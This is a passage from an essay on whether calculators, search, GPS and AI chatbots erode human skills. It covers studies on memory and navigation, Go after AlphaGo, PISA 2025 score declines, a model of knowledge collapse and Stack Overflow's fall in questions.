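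The exception was Grade 4, when American pupils are nine or ten. Those taught with calculators did worse by 0.15 SD, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 44th. Only seven studies contributed to that figure, but an international comparison from 2007 found a similar pattern. Pupils in Year 5, the English equivalent, scored lower in countries that allowed unrestricted calculator use than in countries that limited or banned calculators. In Year 9, pupils with unrestricted use scored higher than those in countries with a ban. Countries differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence by itself. A plausible explanation for both results is that nine-year-olds are still learning the arithmetic that the calculator does, while older pupils have already learned it and are using it to learn something else.

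The evidence is less clear on which pupils benefit. *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (Ellington, 2000) found that weaker pupils' pencil-and-paper skills improved after they used calculators. Hembree and Dessart had found a small loss for weak pupils, though chance could explain it.

An English project of the 1980s and 1990s suggests that how pupils were taught mattered more than whether they had calculators. Its primary schools gave pupils calculators from the start, but also taught them to do sums in their heads by breaking numbers into parts, and expected them to decide for themselves when to use a calculator. In a follow-up that Hodgen and colleagues describe, these pupils understood arithmetic better, were more fluent in it, and used calculators less than pupils from other schools.

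Most of the studies in Ellington's meta-analysis tested pupils immediately after the lessons, and too few tested them again later to show whether the skills lasted. Neither meta-analysis covers adults who have not divided by hand for thirty years, so the claim that calculators have left most people unable to do simple sums remains untested. Calculators are also an imperfect comparison for AI, because pupils still have to work out which numbers to divide before using one, but they can paste a whole question into a chatbot.

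### Memory for facts that people can look up

Search engines took over some of the work of remembering. Sparrow, Liu and Wegner (*Google effects on memory*, 2011) concluded from four experiments that people who expect to be able to look up a fact later are less likely to remember it but more likely to remember where to find it. They also concluded that hard questions make people think of computers.

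The finding that hard questions make people think of the internet did not replicate in a 2018 study. In the original experiment, Sparrow and her colleagues asked students trivia questions, then had them name the colour of words on a screen. After hard questions, students were slower to name the colour of words such as "Google", supposedly because the internet was already on their minds. Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 234 people and found no significant effect. According to FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large about 45% of the time. Sparrow objected that Camerer's team had shown each word repeatedly, changed a task meant to keep people's memory busy, and used outdated computer terms.

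In *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”*, Hesselmann (2020) changed the experiment to meet these objections. The results were still about five times more likely if the effect did not exist than if it did. He also noticed that the original paper is unclear about whether 46 or 69 people took part.

The finding about memory has held up better. Schooler and Storm (2021), in *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information*, found that people remembered facts better when they thought a computer had deleted them than when they thought it had saved them. The difference appeared when a practice round had shown people that saving was reliable, but not when it had shown that saving was unreliable. The participants could evidently still memorise facts and put more effort into those they expected to lose, which is cognitive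 offloading rather than deskilling.

Still, people may learn less each time they offload. The Hechinger Report describes a 2021 paper in which people who searched for information online learned less than people who were given the same information to read. The searchers had found the right material, so poor searching does not explain the gap. Benjamin Storm, one of the researchers on the deleted-files experiments, told UC Santa Cruz (2018) that people who get used to Google recall things from memory less often, and so miss the chance to build the "deeper, higher-level learning structures" that organise what they know. If he is right, forgetting facts would do harm later, in harder subjects, and experiments with trivia would not detect it.

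The overall size of these effects is hard to estimate. *Google effects on memory* (Gong and Yang, 2024) pooled 35 comparisons and found a moderate average effect. But that average has no clear meaning, because the individual results ranged from −0.85 to 4.38 standard deviations and included measures as different as brain activity and people's confidence in their own memory.

### Satellite navigation and the sense of direction

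There is more evidence of a loss in navigation, but most of it is correlational. *GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 23 studies. People who used GPS more knew less about their surroundings (a correlation of −0.18) and rated their own sense of direction lower (−0.25). Both relationships are weak, and differences in GPS use account for only about 3% of the variation in what people know about their surroundings. The correlation with finding the way, the skill that matters most, was 0.07, with a confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.41, which is compatible with harm, benefit or neither. The reviewers also judged that 69% of the studies had a moderate to high risk of bias.

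In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) investigated whether GPS use causes the loss of spatial memory. They had 50 regular drivers in Montreal explore virtual mazes. In one maze, twelve paths, grouped in pairs, led from a central platform into a landscape with mountains and pyramids, and drivers learned which path in each pair led to an object. A driver could memorise a turn ("left when I see the pyramids") or learn where the object lay relative to the landmarks. The researchers then paired the paths differently, so a memorised turn led the wrong way and only drivers who knew the layout did well. Across the tests, drivers who had used GPS for more hours in their lives had worse spatial memory.

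Perhaps people who get lost easily use GPS more. Dahmani and Bohbot reply that feeling they had a poor sense of direction was not what led the heavy users to take it up. They also retested 13 of the drivers about three years later and found that those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more. Neither reply is conclusive, because people can misjudge their own sense of direction, and an unplanned follow-up of 13 volunteers is too small.

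*GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* found that older drivers who depended more on GPS rated their sense of direction lower but did no worse on objective tests. One explanation it offers is that they had learned to navigate before GPS became common. If so, the people most at risk are those who grow up with GPS and never learn to navigate without it. The tool's design may also matter. *Get the unbalance right*, a paper on cognitive offloading, cites research in which navigation aids that helped people learn a mental map seemed to preserve their spatial knowledge, much as guided help protected the Turkish pupils' maths.

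### Chess and Go after the machines won

Chess and Go provide a better test because players may not consult a machine during a serious game. Tournament results therefore measure unaided ability, and the records go back to well before there were machines to consult.

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves professionals made between 1950 and 2021. It used a superhuman program to compare the estimated chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the moves the AI would have chosen. Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman AI arrived. They also played more moves that nobody had played before, and these became associated with better play.

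AI is probably why elite players' moves improved. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of AI's effect on elite players, describes research in which move quality stayed roughly level until a free deep-learning program appeared in early 2017. Move quality then rose by over half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points higher in less than two years, with the largest gains among young players. Korean players who were in the army and had no access to such software did not improve significantly while their peers did, a difference that a general rise in standards would not explain.

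A player can make better moves without reasoning better, by memorising what the machine recommends. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have matched those of an AI much more often since 2017, and suggests that players copy its moves and pass them on. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied 118,348 games played between people since 1600 and found that AI only modestly and briefly disrupted how players open the game. The variety of openings has also declined recently.

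This is compatible with what Shin and colleagues found. If everyone drops the old moves for the same new ones, novelty rises while variety falls, as with the stories that people wrote with GPT-4. But AI may not have caused the decline in variety, which accompanied a shift from many small groups of players who play each other to a few large ones. Players also copied authorities before AI. In 1996 the great player Go Seigen criticised an increasingly popular move, and it soon vanished from professional play.

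People also kept playing chess after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Chess.com announced 25 years later that it had passed 100 million members, though many of those accounts must be inactive. But some players of other games lost heart. The Go player Lee Sedol retired in 2019 and explained that even if he became the best player in the world, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated".

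### Whether the same conditions hold for general AI

Chess survived partly because people enjoy playing it, and because fans and sponsors want to see humans compete. Machines that play better do not spoil that, just as cars did not end running races. Companies buying a translation or a tax return mostly want the result, and have no reason to pay extra for a human to do the work. People may go on learning languages for pleasure, but fewer will learn them to earn a living.

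Skills also differ in how quickly and clearly people learn from their mistakes. A chess player can find out within minutes of finishing a game which move lost it and what would have been better. Programmers also get quick feedback when their code fails to run. A manager who hires the wrong person may take a year to notice, and will never know how the other candidates would have done. This makes it harder for her to learn from AI's advice, or to notice that her own judgment has got worse.

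The ban on machines during play is probably the most important condition. Go players think for themselves during the game and study with AI afterwards, so they get the practice that the fraction solvers missed when they copied answers. Offices have no such rule, and workers on a deadline are tempted to let AI do the thinking. Professional players are also unusual in that they have generally practised hard since childhood. Their success shows that a superior machine can improve a human skill instead of destroying it, but in most jobs somebody would have to create these conditions deliberately.

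### Plato, the extended mind and whether a loss matters

People who lose a skill may be no worse off. Few drivers regret that they cannot harness a horse. To call a loss harmful, we need a reason people should have kept the skill.

Plato's dialogue *Phaedrus*, from the fourth century BC, contains the oldest famous complaint of this kind. Socrates tells a story in which the Egyptian god Theuth offers King Thamus the invention of writing as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that writing will make people forgetful, because they will rely on external marks instead of exercising their own memory. He adds that readers will seem wise without being so, having heard about many things without being taught them. Socrates then complains that a written text cannot answer questions and only repeats the same words.

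Thamus was probably right that people would memorise less, since hardly anyone now learns long epics by heart. But writing let people keep and compare far more than they could remember, and we know his complaint only because Plato wrote it down. Someone can therefore correctly predict that a skill will decline but be wrong that the decline will do harm. His worry that people would seem wise without being so is more troubling, because a student who hands in a chatbot's essay can appear to understand something she has never thought about. The complaint that texts cannot answer questions does not apply to chatbots, which gives them an advantage over books for teaching.

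Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave the best-known modern reply in their 1998 paper *The Extended Mind*. They imagine two people going to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in the notebook where he writes everything he needs to know. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. They say we should count a process outside the head as part of a person's thinking if we would call it thinking had it happened inside. On this view, testing Otto without his notebook is like testing Inga after removing part of her brain. A low score on an unaided test would not show that a person had become less capable, because the ability always belonged to the person and the tool together.

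Clark applied the idea to chatbots in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). He argues that humans have always built thinking systems out of brains, bodies and tools, and that fears that AI will make people stupid often rest on too narrow a picture of the mind. He cites the new moves in Go as a sign that people can become more inventive with AI around. He still wants people to learn when to trust an AI's suggestions and when to doubt them.

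Comparing a chatbot to Otto's notebook makes the chatbot look better than it is. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically, and that he put the facts there because he had accepted them. A chatbot on a phone usually meets the first two conditions. Trusting it automatically would be unwise, since it can be wrong in fluent prose, and most of its answers are things the user has never considered, let alone accepted. Otto also owns his notebook, whereas a company can raise a chatbot's price or change the chatbot overnight, perhaps without the user noticing.

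### Reasons to keep a skill that a machine has taken over

The simplest reason to worry about losing a skill is that the tool that replaced it may be unavailable. Bainbridge's plant operators, for example, had to take over when the machine failed. How much this matters depends on how often the tool fails and what a failure costs. Suppose it fails once in 1,000 uses and someone with the skill can avoid the whole cost. If each failure costs $50, the skill is worth 5 cents per use, and hardly anyone would practise for that. If each costs $1 million, as it might on a ship near rocks, the skill is worth $1,000 per use. The US Naval Academy brought back lessons in navigating by the stars in 2015, partly for fear of attacks on electronic systems. A failure of a widely used AI would also affect all its users at once, so a person who had forgotten how to do something could not ask a neighbour who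 used the same system.

People also need some skill to check a tool that is working, though usually less than they would need to do the job themselves. Someone who can't work out in her head that 48 × 52 is 2,496 can still see that a calculator showing 249.6 is wrong if she knows the answer is about 50 × 50, or 2,500. For other tasks, checking the work takes nearly as much skill as doing it. An editor can't tell whether a summary of a long report has left out the main point unless she can find that point herself.

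People who depend on a tool also depend on its owner. If a firm has forgotten how to keep its own accounts, its software supplier can raise the price up to what it would cost the firm to relearn. The lost ability gives the supplier power over the firm, which can be a harm even if the software never fails or makes a mistake. The harm is more serious if the extended-mind view is right, because a company that controls part of a person's thinking has more power over her than one that merely sells her a service. Competition between suppliers would reduce the danger, as would software that people can run on their own machines.

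Finally, losing a skill may be a harm because doing something difficult may be good in itself. The philosopher Gwen Bradford argues in *Achievement* (2015) that an achievement has to be difficult and that the person has to bring it about competently. Someone who asks a machine for a symphony may get a fine one, but has achieved little.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an extreme case of this loss, in which machines do everything better than people, so that paid work disappears and even cooking or bringing up children no longer requires human effort. He thinks life there could still be very good. People could enjoy themselves, do things for their own sake and adopt artificial purposes, which are goals that only their own effort can fulfil. Golf is an example, because a player who has a robot drop the ball in the hole has not played golf.

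Catholic teaching starts from work instead. Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), is about protecting the human person in the age of AI, according to Newsweek (*Pope Leo's Lent warning cites landmark AI teaching*, November 2026). It joins a tradition that treats work as part of human dignity as well as a way to earn money. John Paul II wrote in *Laborem Exercens* (1981) that through work a person "achieves fulfilment as a human being". In that tradition, work also serves the worker's family and society. A game does not replace this, because other people don't need the player to finish it.

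Chess partly supports Bostrom's view, because millions of people work hard at something that a phone does better. But most of them are also needed by an employer or a family, so their enjoyment does not show that artificial purposes would be enough on their own. The disagreement is partly about values, which experiments cannot settle, but experiments could show whether people who lose useful work and keep their income remain content with hobbies.

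### A test for harmful loss

These reasons can be turned into four questions about any skill that people might lose:

1. Do people need it as a backup, in case the tool fails or its owner withdraws it?
2. Do they need it to check the tool's work?
3. Do learners need it in order to learn something else?
4. Is it worth having for its own sake?

If the answer to every question is no, people can let the skill go. If any answer is yes, they need to ask how much of the skill they need and how many of them need it. A society may need some people who can navigate by the stars, but it does not need every driver to do so. Individuals can also get this wrong while acting sensibly, because each may drop a skill on the assumption that someone else will keep it. Similarly, each expert in Ide's model automates without accounting for the training places that disappear.

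Adults rarely need mental arithmetic as a backup, because almost everyone carries a phone and most sums can wait. An adult who forgets long multiplication therefore loses almost nothing, although a few people enjoy mental arithmetic for its own sake. Adults do need enough sense of size to notice a misplaced decimal point in a bill or a dose of medicine. Children need more, since fractions and algebra are very hard for someone who has to look up 7 × 8, and a child who never develops a feel for numbers loses something important. The Grade 4 results are mild evidence against giving children calculators too early.

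Losing the ability to read a contract can be a harm because the person who signs is bound by the contract itself, even if an AI summarized it wrongly. The skill is seldom needed urgently, since a tenant whose chatbot is down can usually sign tomorrow, and hardly anyone reads contracts for fun. But suppose a chatbot sums up a gym membership as "cancel at any time", and a clause near the end requires three months' notice. At $60 a month, the mistake costs the member $180, and she will not discover it until she tries to leave. The danger is greater if the chatbot belongs to the company that wrote the contract. Asking a second AI would catch some errors, but both systems may make the same mistake, and the member would still have to decide which risks she is willing to accept.

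An ordinary customer therefore needs to be able to find the clauses on price, length and cancellation and compare them with the summary, but not to draft them. A trainee lawyer needs the full skill because drafting and negotiating build on it, and because clients will rely on her to notice what the AI has missed.

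## Falling test scores and who is most affected

If many people were losing the skill to read a contract or check a sum, average test scores across populations should eventually fall. The largest set of such scores comes from PISA, a test of 15-year-olds run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Students take it without a chatbot, so it measures what they can do unaided.

### The size of the fall

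The PISA results that the OECD (2026) published in September cover 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies. Across the 35 OECD countries with comparable results, reading scores fell by 14 points and maths scores by 9 between 2022 and 2025. Science scores fell by 3 points, which is too little to rule out chance. Since 2015, scores have fallen by 28 points in reading, 22 in maths and 7 in science, and the averages in all three subjects are the lowest in PISA's 25 years.

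The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* estimates that students around age 15 gain about 20 points in a year of schooling, but warns against using that number to convert every score difference into years of schooling. For example, according to K-12 Dive, Education Secretary Linda McMahon called a 14-point fall in US reading scores a seven-month loss, which is roughly right if students gain 20 points per school year. But the OECD estimates that American students gain 12 points a year in reading, which would make the same fall more than a year's learning.

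The share of students with poor results in all three subjects depends on who is counted. The OECD's press release puts it at one in five, up from 16% in 2022, while *PISA 2025* (Schleicher, 2026) gives 29%, up from 25%. The higher figures include 15-year-olds the test does not cover, many of whom have left school, and assume that all of them would have done badly.

Reading scores fell significantly in 42 of the 74 school systems with comparable results from both rounds, but eight systems improved in all three subjects. Türkiye gained 18 points in science, 16 in reading and 8 in maths, and Thailand gained at least 13 in each. The United Kingdom held steady in reading and maths and gained 12 points in science. At the other extreme, reading scores fell by 45 points in Latvia and 38 in Israel.

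Students may also be trying less hard. PISA doesn't count towards grades, and students in most countries reported putting less effort into it than in 2018 or 2022. The share of reading answers that were fast and wrong nearly doubled between 2018 and 2025, to 9%, and performance fell most in the later parts of the reading test. Part of the decline may therefore be because students have lost patience rather than skill, though those who give up on a long text still don't learn what it says. The people solving fraction problems without their chatbot similarly skipped more of them.

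### Declines that began before chatbots

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, after most students had taken that year's PISA test. Half of the fall in reading scores between 2015 and 2025 had already happened by then. Scores fell by about 1 point a year between 2015 and 2018, 3 points a year between 2018 and 2022, and 5 points a year between 2022 and 2025. The faster decline after 2022 is consistent with chatbots lowering scores, but they can't explain why the decline was already speeding up before ChatGPT's release.

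The AI explanation fits maths less well. Maths scores stayed close to their 2003 level until 2018 and then dropped sharply. OECD countries lost almost 15 points between 2018 and 2022, or nearly 4 a year, and 9 points between 2022 and 2025, or 3 a year. The fall therefore did not speed up after chatbots arrived.

Between 2018 and 2022, students' success rates in reading fell most on tasks that required them to evaluate a text or combine pieces of information from it, and least on tasks that required them to find a single fact. Students now use chatbots to summarise and compare texts, but they were getting worse at these tasks before they could use chatbots for them.

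Younger children's scores are also evidence of a cause older than AI. Schleicher compared PISA with the 2016 and 2021 rounds of PIRLS, a reading test taken mainly by nine- and ten-year-olds, and found that most of the falls in PISA followed earlier falls in PIRLS. The two tests do not follow the same individuals, and the children who took PIRLS in 2021 were still too young for PISA in 2025. Still, a generation that read badly at ten would probably have read badly at 15 even without AI.

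Adults show a similar trend. The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills tested about 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies, mostly between autumn 2022 and summer 2023. Since the previous survey about a decade earlier, literacy had improved significantly in Finland and Denmark and had stagnated or declined everywhere else. In the United States, the share of adults at the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. People had had chatbots for less than a year when they were tested, so chatbots are unlikely to have caused these declines.

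IQ scores began to fall even earlier in Norway. For most of the twentieth century, each generation in many countries did better on IQ tests than the one before, a trend called the Flynn effect. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018) studied the scores of Norwegian men born between 1962 and 1991, whom the army tested at about 18 or 19. Scores rose for men born up to the mid-1970s and then declined. The same rise and fall appeared when they compared brothers. Because brothers share their parents, neither immigration nor less able parents having more children can explain the decline among them. Something in the men's surroundings must have changed, such as schooling, reading habits or how they spent their free time. The youngest men took the test in about 2010, so chatbots cannot be the cause, and smartphones came too late to explain the turning point.

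Chatbots could be adding to a decline that something else started, and the faster fall in reading scores since 2022 is consistent with that. But scores might have fallen just as far without chatbots, so the fall is not evidence that they contributed.

### What students said about AI

PISA 2025 was the first round to include questions about chatbots. Students reported how often they used them, with ChatGPT given as an example, for four purposes: to summarise a text they had to read, to do preliminary research on a new topic, to draft texts for writing assignments, and "to help me learn". The answer options ranged from never or almost never to daily or almost daily. On average across OECD countries, 14% of students said they never or almost never used AI for any of the four.

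OECD's *Student school life and beyond* compares the science scores of students of similar social background by how often they used AI "to help me learn". Those who used it once or twice a week scored about the same as those who never did. Students who used it almost daily scored lower than both groups, and so did those who used it twice a month or less. The result for occasional users is odd if AI use caused the lower scores, because if every session did a little harm, they should have scored between non-users and weekly users.

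For the three specific tasks, students who did not use AI scored around 20 points higher than those who did. The difference varies a lot between countries. In New Zealand, students who used AI at least weekly to draft their writing scored 36 points lower than other students. They scored 29 points lower in Canada, but 24 points higher in Thailand and 21 points higher in Macao.

The OECD says that these results do not necessarily mean AI lowers scores and "may reflect a complex mix of who adopts AI and how they use it". *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down* (Hong, 2026), published in Fortune, went further and said PISA had found that AI "has led to" a decline in students' skills, although it quoted the OECD's warning a few paragraphs later. The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026) reported that students who used AI weekly "to help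 me learn" did better than everyone else, including non-users. That may be true of the raw scores, but the lead could disappear once the OECD allows for students' backgrounds, because frequent users tend to come from better-off families, whose children score higher anyway.

The wording of the questions limits what anyone can conclude, because a student who asks a chatbot to explain photosynthesis and one who asks it for tonight's answers could both say they use it to help them learn. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Interpreting the results of the PISA 2025 report*, María del Mar Sánchez Vera, a professor of educational technology, argues that the questions leave out what matters, which is how the teacher designs the task. The experiments on learners suggest that she is right to want this information, since the harm appeared mainly when people let AI do the part they needed to practise. The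 comparison also uses scores in science, the subject whose average has hardly changed since 2022.

### Other explanations for the low scores of AI users

Weaker students may use AI more because they need more help, which is known as reverse causation. In a hypothetical group of 240 students, half are strong readers who score 520, half are weak readers who score 460, and AI has no effect on any of them. If 40 of the strong students and 80 of the weak ones use AI to draft essays, the users average 480 points and the non-users 500. The 20-point gap comes entirely from which students use AI.

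Near-daily users are not an obviously struggling group, which weakens this explanation. They tend to be better off than other students and to describe themselves as more curious. They might still be the weaker students within their social class. Some may also have answered carelessly. A student who ticks the last box for every question will appear both very curious and very dependent on AI, and will get a low score if they rush through the science test in the same way. The OECD's adjustment for family background does not correct for either problem.

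Something else could also lower scores and raise AI use at the same time, or lower scores on its own. Each of the usual suspects has some evidence against it:

- **Phones.** The share of students who spend more than an hour a day on social networks has risen by almost 6 percentage points since 2022, but time on digital devices for leisure has fallen overall. Schools that ban phones have less distraction in lessons, yet countries where bans spread fastest did not see better trends in scores. Hatch and Banerjee (2026), in *Highs in the East, Lows in the West, and Concerns All Around*, point to Iceland, which had the largest ten-year fall in reading despite mostly below-average distraction.
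- **The pandemic.** Sweden kept its schools open in spring 2020, and its reading scores fell by 21 points between 2022 and 2025. Costa Rica closed its schools for about 20 weeks, and its scores did not change significantly. The pandemic may have had slower effects, for instance through absence. The share of fourth-graders who missed school at least once every two weeks rose from 10.7% in 2019 to 14.8% in 2023.
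- **Teacher shortages.** Head teachers reported more of them in 2025 than in 2018 but fewer than in 2022, so shortages are a poor explanation for the latest fall.

Phones and the pandemic may still have done harm. The OECD thinks many small causes added up, including less reading for pleasure and more disruption in class.

Country comparisons give conflicting evidence on whether greater AI use goes with lower scores. Science scores are lower where students use AI more, although AI use accounts for only 16% of the differences between countries. But reading scores rose by an average of 4 points in nine systems where more than 40% of students draft texts with AI at least once a week, while the OECD average fell by 14. These systems, all with results from both rounds, are Macao, Thailand, the Philippines, the participating regions of Ukraine, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, Singapore, Mongolia and the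 United Arab Emirates. Reading scores fell by 13 points in Japan and 12 in Estonia, where students use AI less for schoolwork.

Hardly any students used chatbots before the 2022 test, so the level of use in 2025 roughly equals the increase since then. If AI were the main reason for the fall in reading, these nine systems should have been among the worst affected. But several of them had low scores in 2022 and were catching up for other reasons, and improvements in their schools could hide some harm from AI.

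To separate the explanations, researchers would need to test the same students several times and record how they use AI, perhaps from chatbot logs. PISA instead tests different students each time and relies on what they remember about their habits. Reverse causation would become unlikely if students' scores began to drop only after they took up AI. Ruling out shared causes is harder, because a student might get a phone, lose interest in school and start using a chatbot in the same term. That would require access to AI to depend on something unrelated to the students, such as a lottery among schools.

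### Weak students and poor students

Loss of ability and concentration of power would be closely linked if people with less money or education lost the most ability, because they would have less to offer an employer just as AI made their work cheaper. In the PISA results, the answer depends on whether we compare strong students with weak ones or rich students with poor ones. The table shows the average change in points between 2022 and 2025 across 35 OECD countries.

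| Subject | Best-off quarter of students | Worst-off quarter | Gap between rich and poor | Gap between strong and weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | −20 | −4 | −17 | +3 |
| Mathematics | −14 | no significant change | −11 | +8 |
| Science | −8 | no significant change | −13 | +3 |

The last column shows the gap between the score that only the top tenth of students exceed and the score that the bottom tenth fail to reach. In science this gap is now 259 points, the widest PISA has measured. The higher score has stayed level since PISA began to measure science trends in 2006, while the lower score has fallen to its lowest point. However, the gap between strong and weak students was already widening before chatbots.

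Both gaps can change in this way because family background only weakly predicts any one student's score. It accounts for only 12% of the variation in science scores, so many weak students come from well-off homes. The share of the best-off students who fall below the basic level in science rose by about two percentage points between 2022 and 2025. Poor students have lost less ground recently, but 37% of them are still below that level, compared with 12% of the best-off students.

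Tatiana Íñiguez Berrozpe, a sociologist at the University of Zaragoza, told Science Media Centre Spain that reading scores had fallen by 33 points among better-off Spanish students and by 15 among the most disadvantaged. She concluded that neither phones nor AI could explain this. But better-off students use AI more often, so if AI did harm, we would expect their scores to fall further. We would also expect this if upper-middle-class parents now have less free time to help their children, as the sociologist José Saturnino Martínez suggests, so the social pattern does not favour any one explanation.

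### Who uses AI and who learns to check it

Students who never use AI for schoolwork tend to come from poorer families. The OECD suggests that some lack a good device, a stable connection or money for a paid service. So by their own account, poorer students don't rely on AI the most. The four questions can't show whether they use it in a worse way, because two students who both draft essays with AI every week might differ a lot in how much they rewrite.

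There is a little evidence on whether teaching students to check AI helps. About six in ten students said that their lessons had included assessing the quality of information produced by AI, and about a third of all students had done so often or very often. Poorer students reported it less. Among daily users of AI, The Star reports, science scores were 13 points higher for those whose schools regularly set such tasks. But the OECD found no average link between these tasks and science scores once it allowed for the background of students and their schools. The 13-point gap may be a reason to teach every student to check AI, or it may arise because better-off schools do more of everything, including lessons on AI.

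Head teachers of better-off schools also say they are better prepared to teach with digital devices, and their students report slightly less distraction from devices in science lessons (26% against 31% in disadvantaged schools). These differences concern how schools manage technology in general. PISA's questions don't cover whether richer parents limit chatbots at home, or whether they pay for tutors that give guided help while other children use a plain chatbot, and nobody has good international data on either.

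Experiments could show whether the same AI harms some groups more than others, but few have reported results by family background. In one that did, the American university trial of an AI tutor, students whose parents had not been to university seemed to lose more. The Sierra Leone results show larger gains for stronger pupils, but they compare pupils by earlier attainment, not family income.

There is almost no evidence on which adults are most affected, because the doctors, programmers and accountants whom researchers have tested were nearly all well educated. Someone who left school at 16 and now uses a chatbot to write to her landlord may be losing what little writing skill she had, or she may be sending letters she would never have sent otherwise. To find out which, researchers would have to test people like her before they start using AI and again a year or two later, both times without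 AI.

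## Whether society's shared knowledge shrinks

Tests of individuals cannot show whether a society is losing knowledge. Nobody knows all of medicine or engineering, so people rely on what others have worked out and made public. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) call this "general knowledge", which is useful to a whole community and comes from many people's learning. In their economic model, AI that gives people excellent advice can eventually destroy general knowledge.

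### How good advice could drain general knowledge

Suppose a programmer's app crashes whenever it saves a file. To fix it, she needs general knowledge, such as how the database software works, and personal knowledge of what her code does. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that personal knowledge is worthless without general knowledge.

If a programmer investigates a crash in her app herself, she fixes the app and may also discover a flaw in the database software that affects thousands of other programmers. They all benefit if she writes about it in public, but nobody pays her to do so. In the model, she therefore considers only her own app when she decides how hard to work.

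Now suppose an AI agent reads her code and tells her which line to change. She no longer needs to investigate, and it is sensible for her not to. But then she doesn't discover the flaw in the database software. If most programmers do the same, they add little to general knowledge, while what they already know goes out of date as software changes. The process also feeds on itself, because people with less general knowledge gain less from studying their own problems, and so study them less. (Ide's model concerns know-how that novices pick up from experts at work, whereas this one concerns knowledge that strangers share.)

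### The model in symbols

In the strictest version of the model, each person estimates two numbers, one general and one personal, and succeeds only if each estimate is within 1 of the true value.

The stock of general knowledge, X, measures how precise the general estimate is. The typical error is 1/√X, so it is half a unit when X is 4 and a tenth when X is 100. The chance that the estimate is close enough is G(X) = 2Φ(√X) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This chance is zero when X is zero and approaches 1 as X grows.

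The precision of the personal estimate is 1/σ² + e + τ, where 1/σ² is what the person knows without trying, e is her effort and τ is the accuracy of the AI's advice. This assumes that a unit of effort adds a unit of precision. Her chance of getting both estimates right is G(X) × G(1/σ² + e + τ).

Effort costs her e^α/α. The closer α is to 1, the more sharply people cut their effort when it becomes less rewarding. She adds effort until a little more would cost as much as it gains her:

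e^(α−1) = G(X) · g(1/σ² + e + τ)

The function g is the slope of G, which measures how much a little more precision improves her chances. This slope falls as precision rises, so more accurate AI reduces her effort. More general knowledge increases her effort.

The stock then changes from one period to the next:

1/X(next) = 1/(X + λIe) + Σ²

Here λ is how much the community learns from a unit of effort, I is the size of the group that pools its knowledge, and Σ² is how fast knowledge goes out of date. If Σ² is 0.01 and everyone stops learning, a knowledge stock of 10 falls to 9.1 after one period and to 5 after ten.

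Acemoglu and colleagues show that collapse is stable when α − 1 is below 1/4, meaning that a community with very little general knowledge will lose the rest. This happens because the effort needed to maintain a tiny stock of knowledge, X, is proportional to X², while the effort people choose to make is proportional to X^(1/(2(α−1))). With α = 1.2, the second exponent is 2.5. If X falls to a hundredth of its level, the effort needed falls to a ten-thousandth, but the effort people make falls to a hundred-thousandth, which is too little to maintain the stock. With α = 1.5, the exponent is 1, so people's effort falls only to a hundredth, and the stock recovers.

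When α − 1 is below 1/4, a community that starts with plenty of general knowledge can still avoid collapse if the AI is not too accurate. But above a critical value of τ, the community's general knowledge falls to zero no matter how much it started with.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the model and are not from Acemoglu and colleagues, whose paper is purely theoretical. Let α = 1.2, σ² = 1, λI = 1,000 and Σ² = 0.01, and suppose AI with τ = 3 arrives in a community that has reached a steady state without it.

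| | Without AI | When AI arrives | 100 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, X | 8.6 | 8.6 | 0.9 |
| Chance of getting the general part right | 99.7% | 99.7% | 66% |
| Chance of getting the personal part right | 68% | 95% | 95% |
| Chance of success | 68% | 95% | 63% |

The AI makes extra effort about nine times less rewarding. With α = 1.2, people cut their effort by a factor of more than 50,000, so almost nobody adds to general knowledge. Decisions are much better at first, and for about 76 periods people remain better off than they were without AI. Each period is a new cohort of decision-makers and has no set length in years in the model.

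The outcome depends heavily on α. If α is 1.5 and everything else is the same, the stock X falls from about 51 to 8 when the AI arrives, but that is still enough for nearly all general estimates to be right. The success rate rises from about 70% to 95% and stays there.

Even then, AI can still harm people at some levels of accuracy. With α = 1.5 and τ = 10, X would eventually fall to about 0.015 and success to about 10%, although that would take more than 6,000 periods.

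### The decline of Stack Overflow

The best place to look for such a loss is Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers ask and answer questions. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared activity there with activity on similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to those sites.

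The fall has since become far larger. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives these counts from the site's own database:

| Year | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |

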